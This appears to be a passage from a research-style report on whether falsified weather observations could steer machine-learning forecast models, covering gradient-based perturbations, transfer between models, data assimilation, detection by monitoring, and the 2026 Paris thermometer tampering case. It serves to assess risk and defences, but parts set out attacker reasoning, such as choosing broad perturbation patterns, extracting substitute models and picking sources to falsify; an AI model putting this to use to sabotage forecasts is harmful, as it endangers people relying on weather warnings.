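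An intrusion at Japan's space agency, JAXA, in November 2026 came closer to the analysis-feed scenario because it affected a service that distributes rainfall and other weather data. GeekRadar's *JAXA took a rainfall data service offline* (2026) reports that the intruder obtained account names and encrypted passwords for 2,000 users. JAXA shut down the web server and, as a precaution, a separate file-transfer server. Its investigation found no evidence that the intruder had accessed the observation data.

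## Whether learned models amplify what assimilation lets through

Assimilation mainly lets broad patterns through, so the damage from false observations depends on how strongly the learned model reacts to those patterns. If the dangerous inputs are fine-grained patterns that exploit quirks of the network and have no counterpart in the atmosphere, assimilation should remove most of them before the model runs. If they resemble the disturbances that grow into storms, many should get through, because assimilation has to allow corrections of that kind.

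### Disturbances that grow

Let M be the linear approximation of a model's forecast over some period, such as a day, so that a small change δ in the starting state becomes Mδ. The growth of the change is then

‖Mδ‖ / ‖δ‖,

where ‖·‖ measures total size, usually as energy, so that degrees and metres per second count on one scale. The first singular vector is the pattern δ that grows most over the period, and its growth factor is the first singular value. The second grows most among the patterns at right angles to the first, and so on. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) describes how to find them for a neural network by computing its full matrix of derivatives.

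For example, suppose that raising the temperature at either of two places by 1 °C raises the next day's forecast by 1.2 °C at that place and by 1.0 °C at the other. Raising both temperatures by 0.1 °C raises both forecasts by 0.22 °C, a growth factor of 2.2. Raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 °C changes each forecast by only 0.02 °C, a growth factor of 0.2. These two patterns are the singular vectors.

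Suppose a network has a quirk that amplifies the opposed pattern tenfold. Someone who controls the grid would use that pattern, since the network amplifies the broad one only 2.2 times. But in the earlier example of two neighbouring thermometers, 66% of a broad change to the readings reached the analysis and only 9% of an opposed one. Falsifying the readings by 1 °C would therefore change the forecast by 0.66 × 2.2, or about 1.5 °C, with the broad pattern, and by 0.09 × 10, or 0.9 °C, with the opposed one. The opposed pattern would do as much damage only if the network amplified it more than seven times as much as the broad one.

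Singular vectors describe growth anywhere on the map, but an attacker usually cares about one forecast quantity, J, and needs the sensitivity gradient g, which backpropagation computes. The program runs the forecast once, keeps the intermediate values, and then works backwards through the network's layers, multiplying derivatives. If the last layer computes J = 3h and the one before it computes h = 2a − b, the backward pass starts with a derivative of 3 for h, and gets 6 for a and −3 for b. A single backward pass gives the derivative for every input. Changing the inputs one at a time would take about 5 million forecasts for a state the size of GenCast's.

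Higgs (2026) points out that this is closely related to the adjoint method that weather centres use with physics-based models. The gradient is also related to the singular vectors. If σᵢ is the growth factor of singular vector vᵢ, uᵢ the pattern it grows into, and w the list of weights that defines the forecast quantity, then

g = Σ σᵢ (uᵢ · w) vᵢ.

A singular vector contributes strongly to g if it grows a lot and ends up where the attacker wants the damage. Smoothing therefore removes most of g only if the strongest contributors are fine-scale.

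### Random errors and chosen ones

An early result suggested that learned models barely react to tiny errors. In 2023, Selz and Craig compared Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, with ICON, the German weather service's physics-based model. In ICON, the smallest initial errors grew fastest. This is the butterfly effect, in which tiny errors grow quickly in small-scale processes such as convection and then spread to larger scales. In Pangu-Weather, errors grew at the same rate whatever their initial size. That seems hard to reconcile with attacks in which tiny perturbations produce forecasts of gales.

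In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data. They continuously ran each of the four versions of Pangu-Weather, which have time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour version behaved as Selz and Craig had found. In the 1-hour version, small errors grew rapidly, much as in ICON, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, versus 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. They argue that training data with long time steps and a coarse grid leave out the fast, small-scale processes that make tiny errors grow. They don't claim that the 1-hour version has the real butterfly effect, because its training data still leave out small-scale processes and some variables, and an hour is far longer than the time step of a physics-based model. They stress that models without the effect are still chaotic,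 because forecasts from slightly different starting states diverge exponentially.

Newer models produce their own ensembles, and these behave more realistically at large scales. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in five-day forecasts from one date in June 2021. After the first 12 hours, wind differences thousands of kilometres across grew at about the same rate in all five ensembles. At a wavelength of about 400 kilometres, only NeuralGCM among the learned models, which combines a physics-based core with learned components, started with differences small enough to leave room for fast growth, and they did not grow as expected. The other three, including GenCast, started with differences close to the maximum, so the experiment couldn't test fast growth in them at that scale. The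 realistic growth of broad differences is the more relevant result for an attack that has to pass through assimilation.

An optimised perturbation works by its direction, whereas the butterfly effect concerns how growth depends on the size of an error. A model can damp nearly every direction while amplifying a few. Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, demonstrated this with the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather. They perturbed temperature and wind north of 35 degrees latitude, about 13 million values. The full matrix of derivatives would have about 170 trillion entries, so they used the Arnoldi method, which needs only ordinary forecasts. The method adds random noise to the starting state, runs the model for a day and subtracts the unperturbed forecast. It then removes whatever earlier rounds covered and uses the remainder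 as the next perturbation. Eight noise patterns and 12 rounds gave 96 directions, from which they estimated the singular vectors.

They repeated this daily from December 2024 to February 2025. Random noise shrank sharply in the first 24-hour step and took about four days to regain its original size, while the singular vectors grew from the start. In the example they show, somewhat less than a third of the 96 directions grew.

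A model can barely respond to random noise and still react strongly to a well-chosen perturbation of the same size, because noise is spread across all directions. Suppose that perturbations grow along 100 of the 13 million directions and fade along the rest. Random noise puts only 1/130,000 of its variance, or about 1/360 of its amplitude, into the growing directions. A perturbation of the same total size, aimed entirely along those directions, therefore starts about 360 times larger along them.

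The missing butterfly effect limits attacks in one way. If a perturbation's growth rate doesn't depend on its size, halving the perturbation roughly halves its effect, at least while the effect is small. An attacker therefore can't count on an arbitrarily tiny falsification growing into a large forecast error, and has to introduce a large enough change in the right pattern.

Winkler and Denhard's growing patterns were about as broad as weather systems, which is encouraging for an attacker. The temperature changes were mainly near the surface and the wind changes mainly in the jet streams. In a global run, the patterns disappeared from the tropics and concentrated in the middle latitudes, where storms form. Random noise developed into similar patterns within about two days. But the Arnoldi method favours such patterns, because after the first round it builds every new perturbation from the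 model's output, which has already lost most of its noise. The search could easily miss a fine-grained input that the network turns into a large error, whereas backpropagation could find it.

### Where the gradients point

Gradients from learned models are often largest in places that make sense to a meteorologist. In *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025) used backpropagation through their own model, ConvCastNet, to find which parts of the starting state most affected the error in its forecasts of Hurricane Ian. The forecasts began on 23 September 2022, about when the storm formed in the Caribbean. For the first eight days, the sensitivity to west–east wind stayed largely over the Caribbean. At 10 and 12 days, it had spread upstream to the Pacific, Asia and Europe, as expected from how weather systems travel.

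The signs also had a physical meaning. A slightly stronger westerly wind south of the Caribbean islands and a slightly weaker one north of them would each have reduced the error. Together, these changes amount to moving the jet stream slightly south. The forecast depended much less on Hurricane Fiona, which was downstream of Ian. It also depended more on sea temperatures than on land temperatures.

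Averaged over 2020 to 2022, the sensitivity of eight-day forecasts for the northern middle latitudes was highest along and off the eastern sides of Asia and North America, where strong temperature contrasts strengthen storms. But these averages ignore the sign of the gradient, so they don't show whether it alternates over short distances. ConvCastNet's grid spacing is three degrees, so the finest pattern it can represent has a wavelength of over 600 kilometres near the equator. Much of the smoothness therefore comes from the grid, and a finer model could have odd sensitivities at scales ConvCastNet can't represent.

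A comparison with a physics-based model is a better test. Baño-Medina and colleagues made one for Xynthia, a cyclone that hit western Europe in 2010. CW3E (2025), the lead author's research centre, describes the study as a test of whether AI weather models learn atmospheric physics. The study used the second version of FourCastNet, according to *sensitivity fields* (2025). *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (Whittaker and Di Luca, 2025) reports that FourCastNet's gradients for a 36-hour forecast resembled those from the adjoint of a physics-based model. This is the most direct evidence that a learned model can be sensitive to much the same disturbances as a physics-based one, though it covers one storm and a short forecast.

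Whittaker and Di Luca used gradients to search for starting states that would make a heatwave in NeuralGCM as severe as possible. The resulting heatwave was 3.7 °C hotter than any in an ordinary ensemble. Since NeuralGCM calculates large-scale flow from physical equations, its strong response is unlikely to come entirely from quirks of a neural network.

Good forecasts don't guarantee realistic gradients. The toy network of Higgs and colleagues explained 99.99% of the variance in its test data, but its sensitivities were sometimes least realistic where its forecasts were best. Realistic gradients don't have to be smooth, either. The fine-grained sensitivity that made one of the hypothetical dropsonde flights ineffective came from a physics-based adjoint. A perturbation can therefore grow for sound physical reasons and still fail to get through assimilation.

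### Moving a perturbation to another model

A perturbation that exploits the quirks of one network should lose most of its effect in a different one. Vonich and Hakim measured this in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), using perturbations that improve forecasts instead of worsening them. They used GraphCast's gradients to adjust its starting state repeatedly, as an attacker would, but with the aim of making the forecast follow the later weather in ERA5 as closely as possible. Over 732 starting times, this reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average. When they started Pangu-Weather from the same adjusted states, the improvement peaked at 21%, on day four.

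The adjustment may have improved GraphCast's forecasts so much because it corrected real errors in the starting state or because it compensated for faults in the model. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tried to separate these explanations on 36 starting dates in 2017. They first made a small correction to the network's weights and left the starting state unchanged. This reduced GraphCast's forecast loss by 76%, compared with 79% when they adjusted only the starting state. The improvement alone is therefore weak evidence that the starting state was wrong.

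They then added Pangu-Weather as a check, so the program accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. If only GraphCast's forecast improved, the program corrected GraphCast's weights instead. The table gives the average reduction in ten-day error for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level from adjusting the starting state alone.

| Method | Reduction in GraphCast | Reduction in Pangu-Weather |
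|---|---|---|
| Without the referee | 79% | 14% |
| With the referee | 31% | 21% |

Without the referee, less than a fifth of GraphCast's improvement carried over. In the first stage of the refereed search, 17% of the proposed changes helped both models and 45% helped only GraphCast. If harmful perturbations behave the same way, most of an optimised attack's effect is specific to the model it targets. But a substantial part transfers, and someone who deliberately searched for perturbations that transfer would increase that part.

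Vonich and Hakim also found that learned models remove fine-grained noise so effectively that it can build up during optimisation without affecting the forecast, so they added a penalty for sharp differences between neighbouring grid points. An attack computed without such a penalty may therefore look noisy even if the noise does none of the damage. Assimilation could remove the noise and leave the harmful part, so a noisy appearance is weak evidence that smoothing would stop the attack.

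Agreement between these two models doesn't mean a perturbation is physically realistic, because both learned from ERA5 and may share its errors, as Vonich and Hakim acknowledge. Physics-based models don't settle the question either. Vonich and Hakim cite work from 2005 on perturbations that reduced the error of 48-hour forecasts at ECMWF. Those perturbations looked very different depending on how the researchers measured the error, and they often made the first 12 hours of the forecast worse, so they couldn't simply be corrections to the analysis.

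### Plausible changes against model artefacts

*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* compares the attack of Imgrund and colleagues with changes that stay closer to real weather. The researchers studied how small interventions might reduce extreme rainfall. For each of the 219 extreme rainfall events in 2022 that met their threshold, they looked for changes in temperature and wind 12 hours earlier that would make GenCast forecast less rain.

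One set of changes came from the attack, which alters the atmospheric state directly. For the other, GenCast generated the state while its denoising steps were steered towards less rain. Because GenCast continues to denoise after each steering adjustment, the result tends to stay close to the weather in its training data. The perturbation is the difference between the steered and unsteered states.

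The attack removed 95% of the rain in the target areas, while the steered changes removed 31% to 85%, depending on the steering strength. The attack's typical side effects elsewhere were about 5 to 17 times larger. In the examples shown, the attack made the rain almost vanish, while steering moved part of it to neighbouring areas, which is more realistic. The attack's perturbations were also largest at high altitude, although this kind of rain depends mainly on the lower and middle atmosphere, where the steered changes were concentrated.

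This is good evidence that the original attack exploits artefacts of GenCast. It also suggests that artefacts are not the whole problem, because the steered perturbations were smoother from level to level and smaller in total, yet still removed up to 85% of the rain. Neither result shows how a two-day forecast would respond, since the changes had only 12 hours to take effect.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers limited the attack to one of GenCast's two input states, but gave it a budget of 0.07 in normalised units. If the unit is the usual spread of each variable, that is larger than Imgrund and colleagues' budget under either reading of their 0.25%. Also, one of the plausibility tests measured how far GenCast's internal values moved from their usual range, which favours a method that generates the change with GenCast itself.

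Transfer to GraphCast is a more independent test, but the researchers show it for only three events. The attack reduced GraphCast's rain in India and Brazil but not enough in Japan. The steered changes worked in India and Brazil, and partly in Japan. The researchers did not try a physics-based model, which they consider a more rigorous test. They warn that a perturbation may fade quickly in such a model if its winds, temperatures and pressures are out of balance. Assimilation partly enforces this balance, so a pattern that reaches the grid through false observations might last longer than one computed directly on the grid.

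Attacked forecasts of tropical cyclones also show signs of artefacts. In the conference abstract *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, Froelich and Engelke (2026) attacked the operational version of GraphCast on a quarter-degree grid. They could control the storms' tracks, but the forecasts became blurrier and lacked realistic contrasts in temperature, wind and geopotential. The same happened with a version of GraphCast that other researchers had retrained to preserve fine detail. The abstract gives no figures, but its results suggest that changing a storm's track is easier than making the forecast storm look realistic.

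The table sets out how each study bears on an attack through assimilation.

| Study | Model and cases | Was the perturbation smooth? | Did it work in another model? | Did the researchers limit it to patterns assimilation can produce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winkler and Denhard | Pangu-Weather, daily for three months | Yes, but the method favours smooth patterns | Not tested | No |
| Perkan and colleagues | ConvCastNet, Hurricane Ian and three-year averages | Yes, but the grid is very coarse | Not tested | No |
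| Vonich and Hakim | GraphCast, 36 dates | They penalised fine noise | Partly, in Pangu-Weather | No |
| *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, steered changes | GenCast, 219 rainfall events | Yes, from level to level | Yes in two cases and partly in a third, in GraphCast | No |
| Same study, attack of Imgrund and colleagues | GenCast, same events | Less so, and strongest at high altitude | In two cases out of three, in GraphCast | No |
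| Froelich and Engelke | GraphCast, tropical cyclones | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

No known study has put an adversarial perturbation through a gain matrix or an equivalent smoothing step. The available evidence still suggests that assimilation would remove some of these perturbations but not all. Much of what the published attacks exploit is probably specific to individual networks, and some of that would be too fine to survive assimilation. But learned models also respond strongly to broad disturbances that resemble real weather, and assimilation can't remove all of those without also rejecting genuine corrections.

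Physics-based models respond to such disturbances too. Weather centres have used singular vectors since the 1990s to choose starting states for their ensembles, because small changes along them make forecasts diverge. Winkler and Denhard cite an estimate that adding singular vectors to the initial uncertainty shortens the weather's predictable period by about a day. False observations that introduced a broad, growing disturbance into the analysis would therefore probably degrade forecasts from IFS as well as AIFS, and going back to physics-based forecasting would offer little protection. The weakness specific to neural networks would matter most to an attacker who could write to the grid directly.

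## What the attacker must know, and who checks the result

An attacker who controls a group of observations must work out which way to change each one before the instruments take their readings. The false forecast must then go uncorrected until somebody acts on it. Before then, staff at several organisations could notice that the data or the forecasts look wrong.

### Access to the forecast model

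The published attacks on GenCast, FourCastNet and GraphCast all need the model's weights, because they compute gradients through the model. Imgrund and colleagues considered this realistic in 2025 because leading learned models, such as AIFS, GenCast and GraphCast, were generally public. ECMWF has since upgraded AIFS, and NOAA introduced its own suite of learned global models in late 2025, according to The Guardian's *Trump cuts to weather data may make forecasts less reliable, experts warn* (2026). It is less clear which of the versions now in operation anyone can download.

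According to the journalist Clara Hudson, India's government sent monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers with the help of Google's open-source NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AI systems. A model's public weights may still not match the operational system exactly, since a weather service can retrain the model or combine it with local data. The Indian forecasts also drew on decades of rainfall records.

An attacker without the weights can try to infer the model's sensitivities from its outputs. In image recognition, this means submitting many slightly altered pictures and watching how the classifier's output changes. Each submission is a query, and a weather centre runs its model only a few times a day. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 queries, which is at the very low end of what such attacks need, would take 500 days with a model that produces one forecast every 12 hours. At ECMWF's rate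 of four runs a day, they would take 250 days.

Repeated queries are also hard to compare because the atmosphere, unlike a picture, changes between them. Each query therefore tests the model from a different starting state. The attacker never sees the forecast the centre would have issued without the false data, so it is hard to tell what effect the data had. Every query also requires putting false data into a working system, which gives the centre another chance to find it.

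For these reasons, Imgrund and colleagues think an attacker who can only query the model would probably need a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works at many different times. Such a pattern may not exist for a chosen city, because the most influential observations change with the weather.

A substitute model avoids most of these problems. In model extraction, the attacker collects the target's published forecasts, trains a second network to reproduce them, and computes gradients through that network. Imgrund and colleagues expect this to be slow because the attacker can't choose the inputs. But four runs a day produce 1,460 forecasts a year without any interference from the attacker, and each contains many intermediate steps that can serve as further training examples. The copy would still be imperfect because ECMWF's free data include only part of the starting state.

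A simpler approach is to find a perturbation using a public model trained on the same past weather and hope that it also works on the target. Vonich and Hakim's tests suggest that most of the effect would be lost, though a search using two models would preserve more of it. They measured the two-model result only on those same two models, so it doesn't show how well the perturbation would work on a third model that the attacker couldn't run. Withholding the weights would probably make an attack weaker and less predictable, but it wouldn't rule one out.

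### A model of the assimilation system

An attacker who alters observations needs Kᵀg, and the forecast model supplies only g. ECMWF documents its assimilation method in detail, but the gain K in a particular cycle also depends on the background errors, which the centre re-estimates each cycle, and on which other observations arrive and pass the automatic checks. An outsider can therefore only approximate K.

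How much this matters depends on the pattern. In the earlier example of two neighbouring thermometers, suppose the attacker believes the background errors have a correlation of 0.9, but the true figure is 0.99. If the attacker uses a broad pattern and raises both readings by 1 °C, the analysis rises by 0.67 °C instead of the expected 0.66 °C, which is almost no difference. If the attacker uses a fine pattern, raising one reading by 1 °C and lowering the other by 1 °C, the analysis moves by only 0.01 °C at each point instead of 0.09 °C, about a ninth of the planned effect.

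An attack doesn't have to be optimal to do damage. As long as the effects are linear, a pattern of changes that has a correlation of 0.5 with the best possible pattern has half its effect at the same size. An attacker could therefore use a substitute assimilation system, perhaps one with a learned model, like the one Seo and colleagues tested. No known study has measured how closely such a system's gain would match that of a weather centre's system.

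### Acting before the starting state exists

An attacker who falsifies observations has to choose the changes before the analysis exists. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that the attacker forecast the two states the attack will alter. Because GenCast uses 12-hour steps, this would take a 12-hour forecast for one state and a 24-hour forecast for the other. They did not test this. They computed each perturbation on the same ERA5 states they then altered, so their simulated attacker knew those states exactly.

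A real attacker's guess would be wrong by far more than the perturbation. The researchers estimated the background error from 12-hour GenCast forecasts, so an attacker who relies on such a forecast starts with an error of about that size. The full noise budget is either 0.25% or 5% of that error, depending on how one reads their percentages, so the error in the guess is about 400 or 20 times as large as the perturbation.

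This doesn't necessarily defeat the attack. The attacker adds the computed changes to the genuine readings, whatever they are, so the guess only has to be good enough to give roughly the right sensitivities. Errors in position are likely to be the main difficulty. Suppose the ideal perturbation is a regular wave that moves with a storm, and the storm turns out to be 100 kilometres from where the attacker expected it, along the direction of the wave. If the effects are linear, the share of the intended effect that remains is the cosine of the shift, with one full wavelength counted as 360 degrees.

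| Wavelength of the perturbation | Effect that remains after a 100-kilometre error |
|---|---|
| 2,000 km | 95% |
| 1,000 km | 81% |
| 400 km | None |
| 220 km (the finest on a one-degree grid at the equator) | −96%, which means that the attack pushes the forecast the wrong way |

Uncertainty about the starting state therefore weakens fine patterns most, as smoothing does, but broad patterns should often survive it. Planners of targeted-observation flights also have to calculate sensitivities in advance, because they choose the route before takeoff. Dropsondes from such flights have improved some forecasts.

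### Keeping the forecast wrong

Because new forecasts keep replacing old ones, an attacker has to keep falsifying data until someone acts on a forecast. Imgrund and colleagues argue that this could also help the attacker, since the effects of earlier falsifications might carry forward and add to those of later ones. They did not test this either.

The argument holds only if the atmosphere amplifies the false change faster than genuine observations remove it. In the earlier example, one genuine thermometer removes half of the false change in each cycle, so the change keeps growing only if it more than doubles between analyses. With nine genuine thermometers in the same place, it would have to grow more than tenfold. Cycling therefore helps an attacker most when a storm is developing fast and there are few accurate measurements of it.

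Waiting also makes the attack harder. If a disturbance doubles every day, one introduced a day before the event must be twice as large as one introduced two days before to have the same effect. By then, more instruments will have taken genuine readings in the area where the false storm should be forming, and those readings will contradict it.

An attacker hiding a storm has to keep it out of the forecasts until it is too late to prepare, but a single convincing forecast of a false storm might be enough to trigger a warning.

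### Who monitors the observations

According to Dahoui and colleagues, problems affect the quality of ECMWF's observations every week, and sometimes every day. Instruments age, sensors fail and radio interference disturbs measurements. Staff must quickly decide whether to correct the data, stop using them or keep using them as they are. This gives staff plenty of practice at finding bad data, but falsified data would also have many possible innocent explanations.

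ECMWF's long records of each source make small changes easier to find. Suppose one satellite instrument supplies 200,000 independent temperature readings in each 12-hour cycle, and the typical departure from the background is 1.4 °C, as in the earlier example. The average departure would then vary by only about 0.003 °C by chance, so if an attacker added 0.05 °C to every reading, the shift would stand out immediately.

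Changes of the same size that average to zero are much harder to find. They raise the variance of the departures by 0.125%, while chance changes it by about 0.32% from one cycle to the next. Averaged over 30 days, the chance variation falls to about 0.04%, so the increase becomes visible. Detection would probably take longer in practice, because real readings are not independent and changing weather also affects the statistics. This monitoring could expose a long campaign but would probably miss a two-day attack.

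Other weather centres monitor the same instruments, and Dahoui and colleagues say the centres regularly compare results. An anomaly that only one centre finds probably comes from that centre's own processing, while one that all of them find probably comes from the data. These comparisons would help staff trace falsified data to a satellite once its readings began to look odd, but not if the readings looked normal at every centre.

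### Comparing forecasts from different models

A weather service could also check a learned model's forecast against a physics-based one. Imgrund and colleagues consider this defence insufficient. If the service runs the physics-based model only when the learned model predicts extreme weather, it will not check a forecast from which an attacker has removed a storm. They add that a disagreement would not prove the learned model wrong, because learned models have sometimes predicted extreme events earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones.

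The first objection is right about checks that only an extreme forecast triggers, but several services don't rely on such checks. ECMWF runs IFS and AIFS side by side whatever the weather. If a storm were missing from AIFS, it could still appear in IFS, and a forecaster who looked at both would see the difference. The objection is much stronger for a company or small weather service that runs only a learned model.

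The second objection sets too high a standard for the comparison. A forecaster can prevent harm by taking the other forecast seriously, without proving that an attack has taken place. There is good reason to do so when a physics-based model predicts a record-breaking event and a learned one doesn't. The Guardian describes an April 2026 study in *Science Advances* that found that learned models have trouble with record-breaking weather because they tend to predict something closer to past events. Physics-based models don't have this problem. According to Scientific American's *AI Couldn't Forecast the Texas Floods* (2025), the best forecasts during the Texas floods of July 2025 came from traditional models designed for local, high-resolution forecasting, while learned models and global models in general were far less accurate.

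These failures also make an attack harder to detect. If learned models miss some extreme events anyway, a forecaster who sees one miss a storm has little reason to suspect sabotage. Suppose the two kinds of model seriously disagree ten times a year for ordinary reasons, and an attack causes one more serious disagreement every ten years. Only one disagreement in 101 would then be due to an attack. Forecasters would probably treat it as ordinary uncertainty, so they might still issue the right warning but wouldn't discover the attack.

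Comparing IFS with AIFS works best against an attack that exploits a quirk of the learned model. A broad, growing disturbance in the analysis both models start from could skew both forecasts, and their agreement would then give forecasters false confidence.

A forecast from another centre is a more independent check because that centre makes its own analysis. It isn't fully independent, since many centres use the same satellites and would receive the same false readings. But each centre has its own background, error estimates and rules for selecting data, so an attack computed for one centre's gain matrix should produce a different pattern, and probably a weaker effect, at another.

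Forecasters would catch an implausible result, such as the attacked heat-wave forecast, more easily than a believable one, such as the attacked forecast of Cyclone Amphan. Their review also protects only the people whose forecasts they check. A farmer who receives a monsoon forecast can't easily compare it with forecasts from other models, and has to rely on the sender's checks.

### The Paris thermometer

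In April 2026, a thermometer at Paris Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded two sudden evening spikes, according to Antena 3's *Anchetă în Franța*, a report based on New York Times coverage. On 6 April, the temperature jumped from 17.8 °C to 21.1 °C at 7 pm, then fell slowly over the next hour. On 15 April, it rose from 16.1 °C at 9 pm to 22.2 °C at 9:30 pm and was back at 16.1 °C half an hour later. Each spike set the highest temperature of the day.

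People had bet on that number. On Polymarket, an online prediction market, they staked almost $1.4 million on the daily maximum in Paris over the two days. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report that successful bets on 22 °C paid one user $14,000 for the first day and another $20,000 for the second. (They give 22 °C as the reading on both days.)

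Several people quickly noticed the jump. Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, alerted the national weather service, Météo-France. The head of a weather-risk company received an automatic alert and saw that the jump had occurred at only one station. NPR (2026) reports that local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. According to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*, Météo-France then filed a complaint with the airport police, based on physical findings on an instrument and an analysis of the sensor's data.

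The cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and assigned it to France's anti-cybercrime office, according to Clubic's *Polymarket bloqué en France* (2026). On 16 July, the French gambling regulator, ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket. ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) gives the site's promotion of illegal gambling as the reason. Open's *Stangata su Polymarket, anche la Francia blocca la piattaforma di scommesse* (2026), citing Reuters, lists the tampering investigation among the reasons. Both news reports still describe the tampering as a suspicion. The theory that someone used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer came from online forums, and the July coverage doesn't report that investigators have confirmed it.

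The suspected target was a recorded value because the bets depended on it. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) confirms that Polymarket settled them using readings from the airport, so one false reading could decide the outcome directly. The culprit, if there was one, didn't need a forecast model, knowledge of assimilation or a prediction of the atmosphere's future state. By the evening, the genuine maximum was already clear, so it was easy to tell how high the thermometer had to go. The false value had to last only minutes, because later readings couldn't lower the day's maximum. Polymarket has since switched to another airport's data, but the incentive to tamper remains.

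The same spike would have been a poor attack on a forecast. It could have passed the background check in the earlier example, which had a limit of about 7 °C. But if ten equally good thermometers had measured the same air, and one had read 6.1 °C too high, the analysis would have risen by only 0.55 °C, even without the Huber norm. A brief spike also might not have appeared in the reports that the assimilation system used.

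Gamblers have tampered with weather records before. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, the historian Jamie Pietruska describes how gamblers in American cities in the 1920s offered weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify hourly temperatures. In St. Louis, gamblers altered the figures while messenger boys carried them to newspaper offices. The US Weather Bureau responded by asking newspapers to reject any report with erasures. Like the suspected culprit in Paris, these gamblers wanted to change an official number and did not need to deceive a forecaster.

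In July 2026, four scientists, including one who works on AIFS at ECMWF, wrote in *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising*, an opinion article for MIT Technology Review, that the risks are fairly manageable for now but could grow much larger. They expect human monitoring or existing statistical methods to catch tampering with a single station in most cases, although they note that the Infoclimat members noticed the Paris spikes by chance. A Swedish summary, Omni's *Experter varnar*, had a less cautious headline, which said that weather data would be the next target for sabotage.

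They worry more about someone who remotely alters readings from many stations at once, each by an amount that looks plausible. They argue that existing checks struggle to catch this, and that a careful investigation can take hours or days, while forecasts have to go out on time. They imagine traders who distort forecasts of wind and solar power to move electricity prices, and a hostile state that triggers a false warning or suppresses a real one. They recommend continuous monitoring of stations, protection against adversarial attacks throughout the AI system, and clear responsibility for the data at every step from station to forecast.

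Their concern about coordinated changes is consistent with how assimilation treats observations that agree with one another. The Paris case supports it less well, because it involved one instrument, large and obvious errors, and a payout that didn't depend on any forecast. The case does show that a modest sum may be enough to make someone tamper with a weather instrument.

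## Whether forecasting directly from observations changes the answer

An attacker who falsifies observations has so far had to work through the gain, which smooths every change and which outsiders can only approximate. Several research groups are now building forecasting systems without a conventional assimilation step. In defence of their grid-space attack, Imgrund and colleagues argue that such systems would "enable directly computing gradients to the individual observations". They are right, and ECMWF scientists have already computed such gradients for their own purposes. But computing a gradient for every reading does not give an attacker the ability to change them all.

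### From readings to a forecast

ECMWF calls its research in this area AI-Direct Observation Prediction (AI-DOP). Its GraphDOP model takes in 12 hours of satellite and conventional observations and predicts the observations of the next 12 hours. *AI-DOP*, an ECMWF newsletter article by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, describes three stages. An encoder assigns each observation to the nearest point on a global grid with a spacing of about one degree, and summarises the observations at each point in 1,024 numbers. Training determines what these numbers represent, and they are not temperatures or winds. A processor steps them forward three hours at a time, and a decoder converts them back into readings for any place and time.

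GraphDOP uses no analysis in training or in operation. For June 2022, its forecasts of near-surface temperature in the northern middle and high latitudes started with a typical error of 1.8 °C, compared with 2.4 °C for IFS at the same resolution. They remained more accurate until about day four. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were similarly accurate for the first day or so, and then IFS was better.

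ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (3 November 2026) describes an experimental prototype that now runs daily on live data. It uses a version of AIFS trained only on observations, at grid spacings of about 100 and 30 kilometres. Unlike GraphDOP, it takes observations that other software has already gridded. The model builds its starting state by stepping through the latest 30 hours of data in five six-hour windows, without an IFS analysis. The data pass through the same pre-processing system as those for 4D-Var, and ECMWF lists real-time quality control among the remaining challenges. In April, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) noted in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* that the operational AIFS still depended on 4D-Var.

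*End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents Aardvark Weather, which is also a research system. Its encoder turns observations from up to 24 hours before the forecast starts into a gridded state with 1.5-degree spacing. A processor then forecasts one day at a time, and a decoder produces forecasts for individual weather stations. Aardvark uses no background. It also has no separate bias correction, because the network can learn the instruments' biases in training. However, its training relied on ERA5 and therefore on conventional assimilation. Aardvark uses about 8% of the observations available to conventional systems. In tests on 2018 weather, it matched or beat the main US physics-based model for most variables and lead times, and came close to ECMWF's for most variables.

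A third system, *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), replaces only the assimilation step. Its network turns about 10 million observations from a 24-hour window into an analysis in under a second, again without a background. Existing learned forecast models can start from this analysis without retraining.

### Gradients for individual observations

In a conventional system, the sensitivity of a forecast quantity J to the observations is Kᵀg, which requires one backward calculation through the forecast model and another through assimilation. GraphDOP has no separate K. If F is the whole network and y is the list of observations, then J = F(y), and a single backward pass gives ∂J/∂y, which has one number for each observation.

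Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) computed these numbers in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* to see whether the model had learned real atmospheric processes. For a 12-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean, the most influential radiances from one channel of a microwave instrument were west of the island, where its weather comes from. For a storm that hit Ireland in November 2022, the influential humidity readings were just west of Ireland in the one-day forecast and farther west in the two- and three-day forecasts.

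The most influential type of instrument can also change with lead time. For temperatures about 1.5 kilometres up at balloon stations on the Antarctic coast, the balloons' own readings contributed slightly more to one-day forecasts than any satellite channel, but the satellite channels contributed more to four-day forecasts. An attacker could use the gradients to identify which source to falsify.

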